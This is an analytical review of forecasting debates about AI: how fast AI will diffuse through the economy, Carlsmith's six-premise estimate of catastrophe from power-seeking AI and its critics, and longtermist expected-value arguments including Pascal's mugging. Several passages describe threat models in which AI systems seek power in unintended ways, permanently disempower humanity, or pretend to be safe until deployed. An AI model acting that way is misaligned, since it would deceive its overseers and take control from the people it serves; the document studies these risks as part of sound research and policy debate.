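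The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI, but he wants to give equal weight to the post-war productivity boom, which no radical new technology drove, and the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. An EA Forum member set out Eli Dourado's scepticism in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. Dourado points out that American productivity grew more slowly in the smartphone era than at any other time in the past century, so a technology can be widely used and still add little to growth. However, the forecasters think that AI, unlike the dynamo, could redesign the factory around itself.

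### The case for explosive growth

Karnofsky's blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021) argues that AI able to automate science, which he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), could fit many decades' worth of discoveries into a few years. If he is right, the time firms take to adopt today's chatbots is a poor guide to how fast later systems will spread, because those systems would design robots, run companies and work out how to deploy themselves. He also denies that present growth is a safe baseline. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would have to produce more than today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at that rate must therefore be temporary, though this does not show that it will end soon or by speeding up.

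In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The economy would double in under three years instead of about every 23. His argument starts from a feedback loop that, on some accounts, made growth accelerate over much of human history. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. The loop broke when families in richer countries began having fewer children. If AI can do people's work, including research, higher output can pay for more AI workers and the loop starts again.

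A simplified model shows how much this requires. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out annually. The economy then grows by 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. If discoveries quadruple what each dollar of capital produces, growth rises to 0.25 × 1.33 − 0.05, or about 28%. But output per dollar would have to rise that much on farms and building sites as well as in software, and the model leaves out how long that would take. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation and still expect the increase to take decades.

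Suppose a new drug needs three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and approval. AI that speeds up the laboratory work tenfold reduces the total from 10 years to 7.3. Reducing it to two years would also require shorter trials. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), advocates of rapid diffusion think highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Better-designed trials might be shorter, but a regulator also has to decide how much risk patients should bear, and AI's ability does not settle that question. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that speculative writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

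### Whose caution sets the pace?

The *AI 2027* team replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), with Alexander as lead author. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast a technology spreads. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but doctors could simply open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. People can consult a language model much as they would an assistant, without their employer's approval and sometimes against its rules.

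Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that having access to AI is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In their original essay, they similarly noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

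Hours measure how far work has changed better than headcounts do. They can still understate AI's influence, since an official can get the basis of a major policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The AI Futures Project suspects this happened with American tariff rates in April 2025, because popular models recommended much the same formula when asked. The government denied it.

Bold users matter most where they need little cooperation from others. *AI 2027* gives the leading roles to AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models, so the usual delays barely affect them. They could develop very capable AI while the rest of the economy looked much as it does now. The AI Futures Project then has to explain how that AI would change the rest of the economy. It suggests that a superintelligence could, among other things, influence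 bureaucracies to cut red tape. The project concedes that robots and factories face higher barriers.

Slow diffusion is therefore a better objection to forecasts of rapid growth than to forecasts of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse a new ability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their argument that this risk can be managed depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and how well society can prepare.

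The most important exchange is about self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours of practice. It concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and sees no reason why that should last. An AI that learned from experience as efficiently as a person could improve before a whole industry had deployed it. This makes self-driving cars weaker evidence about AI in general, but a more efficient learner would still need a licence, insurance and a fleet of vehicles.

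### Where the two camps still disagree

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, and can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans.

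Both camps expect AI to be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI. When AI takes over a task, people will move to others, and another step will become the bottleneck. Both also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. They think AI might outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

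Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether an AI can learn to do nearly all human work before it has done much of it. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI companies will automate their own research and that the resulting systems will quickly gain the remaining abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because some of those abilities require feedback from real use, which can come only as fast as people adopt the technology. They add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

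Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the deployment of strong AGI would be abnormal, but this concedes less than it seems to because of how they define AGI. They treat it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so a system that excelled in the laboratory but could not yet work in a hospital or a ministry would not qualify. By the time they would call something strong AGI, much of the difficulty of adopting it would already be over. They do admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

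According to a commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would have to handle unfamiliar people, websites and errors without years of feedback from each setting, and he doubts that a laboratory can produce this ability.

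### What the 2026 figures show

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged Census Bureau survey question. The share will reach 80% in about ten years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little over four if it grows exponentially at its recent rate.

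Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2025) cites a finding that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two. Worker surveys give higher figures partly because large firms employ many of the workers but are a small share of firms. Some of the difference may also come from employees who use AI on their own initiative, as the AI Futures Project describes. Both kinds of survey can count occasional users together with people or firms that have reorganised their work around AI.

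Among large companies, the use of AI is spreading faster than profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. An electrified factory would have shown a similar lag in profit while its owner was still paying for the new building, so the figures fit a delay in profit better than a failure to produce it. They don't support the idea that today's agents remove the delay themselves.

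Software provides the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because programmers adopted AI early and their work is digital. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the bottleneck. They also expected competition to cancel out some gains, as when lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce more work and neither gains an advantage.

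The wider economy also looks ordinary so far. In their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan cite his observations that economic growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5%. He also found employment and wages rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Young workers are an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

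AI companies' revenue growth supports the forecasters' case. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's at over $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). If both recent figures are right, the two companies take in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about four years, and the economy would no longer look normal.

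The AI Futures Project suggests that what users will pay for AI may be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. That is reasonable for an individual who pays every month for a tool that saves time, but a company may be paying for an experiment, and McKinsey's flat profit figure suggests that many companies have yet to see a return. Fast revenue growth from a small base also doesn't show how large the market will become.

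These results give little reason to favour either camp because both expected something like them. *AI 2027* never claimed that AI short of strong AGI would transform the economy, so slow releases and average growth do not refute it. Rapid revenue growth does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and work, notes that the labour-market data cover two years of a process that has usually taken decades. Even a long delay in productivity gains would not rule out an eventual transformation, since electricity transformed the economy after a similar delay.

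Evidence about how AI learns would be more useful. If a system could learn an unfamiliar job and do it dependably after a few weeks' practice, that would cast serious doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise, even if growth were still 2% or 3%. *AI 2027* would be harder to defend if a company automated its AI research and then still needed years of customer feedback to make a reliable office assistant. The two camps wrote in November 2025 that they were working together on measures that could distinguish between their predictions early. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular kinds of work.

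## Multiplying guessed probabilities

To estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, forecasters often list the steps that would lead to one, guess the probability of each and multiply the guesses. Critics object that the result has false precision, meaning that it implies more exact knowledge than the evidence supports. An example would be a risk of "5.14%" derived from a handful of hunches. An estimate of "about 5%, but possibly 1% or 40%" makes the uncertainty explicit, although critics can still ask whether the 5% deserves any weight.

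Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The report covers one type of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control from humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people and the world. Carlsmith's premises cover the period up to 2070, and each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

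| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
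| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

He also explains his doubts about each premise. The second could fail if collections of specialised programs did most of the work without planning as agents do. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing might expose many failures. Smaller accidents would probably come before a trillion-dollar one and might prompt people to act. Even $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of humans losing control.

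Modest changes to these judgements have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five credences by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Shifts of twenty points give a range from 0.5% to 25%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

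In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not say in his note which premises he had revised, but adding eight percentage points to the probability of each of the first five would be enough. The estimate had at least doubled in about a year, but the change was no bigger than the swings he had already reported.

Only Carlsmith's first premise is about timing. Someone who is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070, and accepts his other credences, gets a total of 7.9%. A forecast of early AI therefore raises his total by at most about half, unless early arrival also makes the later steps more likely by leaving less time to prepare.

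### Do the premises have enough support?

Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of blog posts, that well-known estimates of existential risk are much too high. In 2023 he criticised Carlsmith's report for moving too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems would seek it. Almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, could achieve its goals more easily with more power. That does not mean the agent would try to disempower humanity, since an attempt might fail or do the agent more harm than good. Carlsmith therefore needs evidence of what AI systems will be disposed to do, as well as of what would help them.

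Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and do not establish the conclusion on which the argument for catastrophe depends. This criticism has little bearing on Carlsmith's case, which is informal and deliberately avoids relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function. The objection about toddlers and toads is more relevant to his case.

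A critic who undermines even one premise can reduce the total by any factor, whereas becoming certain of a premise that started at 40% multiplies it by only 2.5. Cutting the fourth credence from 65% to 6.5%, for example, brings the total down to 0.5%. However, a weak argument for a premise does not show that the premise is false. A reader who rejects the argument has to return to what they would have believed without it, and Thorstad's and Carlsmith's starting beliefs are very different. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise already means he thinks it is more likely false than true.

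### Does splitting the argument make catastrophe look unlikely?

Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposite complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a LessWrong post that includes Carlsmith's replies. He thought 5% was far too low and partly blamed the method, because people who want to seem reasonably unsure tend to put each step somewhere around 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's ultimately successful campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail.

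Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires five failures, each with a probability of 20% if the world's institutions are competent and 80% if they are not. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely will give each failure, considered alone, a probability of 50%, and five of those multiply to 3.1%. But the first failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, so the second should get 68%, the third 76%, the fourth 79% and the fifth 80%. The correct product is 16%, about five times the forecaster's 3.1%.

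Soares suspected that Carlsmith's later credences had not risen enough in this way. Carlsmith was sympathetic about the fifth premise and said he had been thinking about raising its probability, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be one in which it takes over. But he denied that long lists of steps are always misleading. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you does require several unlikely events. He thought his own argument requires at least three things: AI must arrive, controlling it must be difficult, and people must fail.

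One version of the argument in Carlsmith's report has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This result is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he chose the probabilities to be consistent with his original answer.

Jeff Kaufman also defends the method. Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman writes that he wanted it to work and that, before calculating the probability, he had decided how high it must be for him to sign up. He thinks going through the steps helps forecasters avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan.

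Judging by Soares's estimates, the number of steps seems to explain little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. In the six-premise version, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or 69% overall. The extra steps lowered his answer by about a tenth, while Carlsmith's 5% is less than a tenth of either figure. If both men assumed that APS systems would arrive and kept their other credences, Soares's estimate would be 81% and Carlsmith's 8%.

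Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how hard AI will be to control and how people will respond to early accidents. Soares called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics but expected it to change little. He did not think governments would even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith cited the strong reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares also doubted there would be a trillion-dollar warning about AI at all, because he thought few AI systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone.

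Soares then applied the same method to survival. If survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then cautious-looking credences of 50%, 75% and 60% give humanity a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. That is a good answer, but a catastrophe could also happen without all six of his premises, which is why he describes his estimate as a lower bound.

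Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a range of values for each step instead of a single number. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true figure was below 3%. Ranges tend to produce this pattern because one low value can make the whole product small. If each of the five failures in the example has a separate, even chance of being 20% or 80% likely, the average product is 3.1%, but half of the possible combinations give about 0.5% or less.

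The average matters more than the typical case to someone deciding whether to take precautions, because the chance of living in a dangerous world is a reason for caution. The average also rises if the steps tend to go wrong together. Carlsmith tried a similar calculation with ranges and warned that it missed some of these correlations between steps.

### Can anyone justify the numbers?

Soares and Carlsmith both assume that their credences are worth arguing about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, question whether others have reason to accept such credences. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that none can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

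One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Forecasters have compared human extinction with the extinction of animal species, and AI with the industrial revolution or with accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

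Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress or government. Cotra's comparison with the brain is much less certain, and it does not address whether people would lose control of the resulting system.

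That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary forecasts is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Suppose both forecast events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. With the Brier score, another common rule, it would take around a trillion.

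The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred in the test has a probability below 1%. If both people forecast the same events, and all had true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Overestimation of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. But nobody has a thousand resolved cases that resemble the loss of control over a superintelligence, so the test can't show whether people overestimate that risk. Estimates of it also differed by a factor of at least 100 between some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

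### The case for stating a number anyway

Alexander has long defended the use of rough numbers. His essay collection *Science and Pseudoscience* includes *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that people can sensibly give probabilities for one-time events. His simplest reason is that numbers communicate better than words. An expert could describe both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 as "unlikely", but a space agency might make different plans for each.

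A probability also doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Someone would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and would give the same chance to a coin they suspect is biased without knowing which way. People can ask how much evidence a number is based on. Alexander treats "this scientist gives a 20% chance of catastrophe" as the same kind of statement as "this scientist believes the danger is real". Neither replaces an argument, but both can be a reason to read the scientist's arguments.

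Alexander adds that people who often state probabilities tend to be well calibrated: things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Superforecasters' extra digits are informative too, since events they put at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. This is a good answer to the view that all numerical judgements about unique events are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that forecasts about AI are well calibrated, because the research tested forecasters on questions whose answers later became known. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held view.

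Alexander's weakest claim is that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his essay point by point, criticizes his use of that figure. Applied to Carlsmith's argument, the rule gives different answers depending on how a person divides the question. Complete ignorance gives 50% if they consider the catastrophe as a whole, 12.5% if they consider three premises separately and 1.6% if they consider six. Alexander does not think anyone is that ignorant, because people know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts. But they still have to decide how much each of these facts should change their estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify that judgement.

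The best argument for stating a number, and the one behind Lifland's law-school example, is that people who refuse to state one still act on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster by a tenth. If that chance is *p*, the rule prevents an average loss of 0.1 × *p* × $1 trillion, which is more than $10 billion only if *p* is above 10%. An official who rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as though *p* is below 10%. Stating that estimate lets other people challenge it.

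However, the official only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 10%. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% differ a hundredfold but lead to the same decision. A decision therefore still requires a judgement about *p*, but a much less precise one than Carlsmith's 5%.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends proposing several courses of action and choosing the one that best survives criticism. This works when a plan has a flaw that everyone can recognise. But an obvious criticism of any expensive precaution is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and the precaution's defenders then have to discuss how likely the danger is.

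A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* points out that someone who can halve a risk may want to do so whether it starts at 27% or some other figure. The commenter prefers methods for "deep uncertainty", which are used to find robust plans of the kind titotal recommended. This approach is sensible for choosing between ways to reduce the same risk, but less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because halving a 10% risk prevents a thousand times as much expected harm as halving a 0.01% risk.

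### Private decisions and public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to private use of these estimates. They largely agree with Alexander about unique events in principle, and write that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A person choosing a career can act on a hunch about AI because they bear most of the consequences if they are wrong. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject its estimate, so it owes them an explanation, which a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide.

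Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, dismisses their essay as a misunderstanding of basic probability theory. That misses their point, which is about evidence and political legitimacy. Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, addresses the political question directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities can be useful for policy even for rare or unique events.

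One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they apply their standard unevenly. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, with no better reference class than Carlsmith's estimate. The reader asked why governments should look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not insist that those policies also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but does not reduce the risk.

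Another reader pointed out that an estimate of overall risk does not show what a policy would achieve. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two officials who accept Carlsmith's 5% could therefore disagree about whether a law would raise or lower the risk.

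Carlsmith's premises are more useful for public policy than the product of their probabilities. An official could justify testing AI systems for deception because a system might pretend to be safe until its makers deploy it, which is one of the possibilities behind the third premise. Other people can examine that reason without agreeing on an overall probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) similarly matches the claims it examines to Carlsmith's premises. A ban on advanced AI would need much more justification, because it would sacrifice so much that the size of the risk matters a great deal, and nobody can yet estimate that size well enough to persuade a reasonable opponent.

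The safety rule's 10% threshold was based on counting the disaster as a loss of $1 trillion. If the loss includes every possible future life, the threshold falls so low that the risk might exceed it even after accounting for Thorstad's doubts.

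## Small probabilities of vast outcomes

In the last section's example, a $10 billion safety rule was worth its cost only if the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster was above 10%. Longtermists would count a much larger loss, because an AI that wiped out humanity would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. There might have been so many of these people that even a very unlikely catastrophe would be worth spending a great deal to avoid. A longtermist can therefore think that dangerous AI will probably not arrive this century and still consider it a higher priority than malaria.

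This reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. By his lowest estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1% of what they could support. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should accept that delay if it reduces the risk of losing everything by one percentage point.

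Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more modest figure that leaves out space travel and digital minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could still live full lives. Suppose a project reduces existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million. Its expected benefit is

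10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times the benefit of a charity certain to save a million people today. Yet the project has a 99.999999% chance of making no difference.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also used a doubtful technological forecast in this kind of calculation. He suggested that people now alive might enjoy the resources of other galaxies if a singularity or a cure for ageing came soon enough. He thought technological forecasts had such a poor record that nobody should confidently put the chance of this below, say, 1%, and that 1% of an astronomical benefit could still be astronomical. A poor record is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but it doesn't justify 1% in particular, since 101 mutually exclusive predictions cannot all have a probability of at least 1%.

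### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill developed this reasoning into a general thesis about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money. They argue that the best options overall are close to the best for the far future, and do much more good in the far future than in the next century or so. They compare these options with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

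Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on a large expected number of future people. This number is an average weighted by probability, so unlikely but enormous futures dominate it. In *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, Thornley calculates that a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives a century, is enough for an expected 10¹⁴ future lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle space or create conscious digital minds. They also test the argument with lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

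People today must also be able to affect that future predictably. The effects of most actions fade, but some conditions last once they begin. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence, which could copy itself and would never grow old, might be another. Preventing bad rule of this kind matters even to people who see no loss in happy lives that never begin, because a large population might exist either way and its quality of life would be at stake.

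Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence about the value of AI safety work. They report that experts tend to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1–10%, and they assume 0.1% over the coming century to be cautious. They guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a trillion for each $100. On their main estimate of the future population, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their lowest estimate, it does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on bednets.

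The same reasoning changes the decision about the safety rule. The rule costs $10 billion, which would save 2.5 million people if a government spent it on bednets. If the disaster would eliminate 10¹⁶ future lives and the rule cuts its probability by a tenth, the rule does more good than the bednets as long as the probability without the rule is above 1 in 400 million.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

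Yudkowsky himself pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that a person who always maximises expected value is easy to exploit. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can always threaten more people. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Adding an arrow (^) hardly makes the story more complicated, and standard versions of Occam's razor give simpler hypotheses a higher probability. The number of people threatened can therefore grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks, and once the number is large enough, a victim who maximises expected value should pay.

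Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution when he wrote *Pascal's Mugging*, and he invited philosophers to find one. One possible solution is to give claims about vast numbers correspondingly tiny probabilities, but he later pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* that the victim would then have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after seeing overwhelming evidence of the magic.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, whose wager on God's existence relied on an infinite reward. The mugger says his own powers are finite, but Pascal still gives him his wallet in return for a promise of magic the next day.

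Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one.

Critics charge that the longtermist case for acting on AI relies on the size of the stakes where it should rely on evidence. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation illustrates this. On their main population estimate, $100 would still do as much good as saving a million lives even if the estimate of how much $1 billion reduces the risk were a million times too high, so better evidence about AI could hardly change the conclusion.

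Bostrom's 2013 paper is open to a related complaint. He wrote that perhaps the strongest reason to judge existential risk significant was "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake", but the number of people who might live in the future does not make a catastrophe any more likely. His next sentence suggests he meant only that a small risk can matter a great deal in practice. This claim about what to do is defensible, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

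### Surviving more than one century

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on one of his papers, Thorstad argues that such calculations exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. One of his objections is that they treat surviving the present danger as securing the whole future, when people who survive this century will face new risks in later ones.

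Suppose the risk is 10% in every century, which is the low end of the range Bostrom called typical for this one. If humanity survives this century, the next is certain to begin, the one after has a 90% chance of beginning, the one after that 81%, and so on. The expected number of future centuries is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

If we keep Bostrom's assumption of a billion people per century, the expected future contains 10 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. His project, which reduced this century's risk by 1 in 100 million, then saves an expected 100 lives instead of 100 million.

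Greater danger makes the project less valuable. At 20% a century, the expected future is only five centuries long and the same reduction saves 50 lives. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life at either level of risk, because 10% of ten centuries and 20% of five centuries are both one century. Longtermists who stress how dangerous the world is therefore weaken their own case, unless the danger will soon pass.

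To recover the astronomical value, longtermists must assume what Thorstad calls a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk falls to one in a million per century from the next century on, Bostrom's project saves about ten million lives. If it falls only to 1%, the project saves 1,000. The dangerous period also has to be short, because after twenty more centuries at 10% risk per century, humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving to reach the safety.

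Longtermists have suggested that settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth, or that a well-designed superintelligence could guard against other threats. Distant settlements would help more against an asteroid than against a hostile AI, which might follow people into space. Counting on a protective superintelligence means accepting another speculative forecast about AI, and anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion has reason to question that forecast too.

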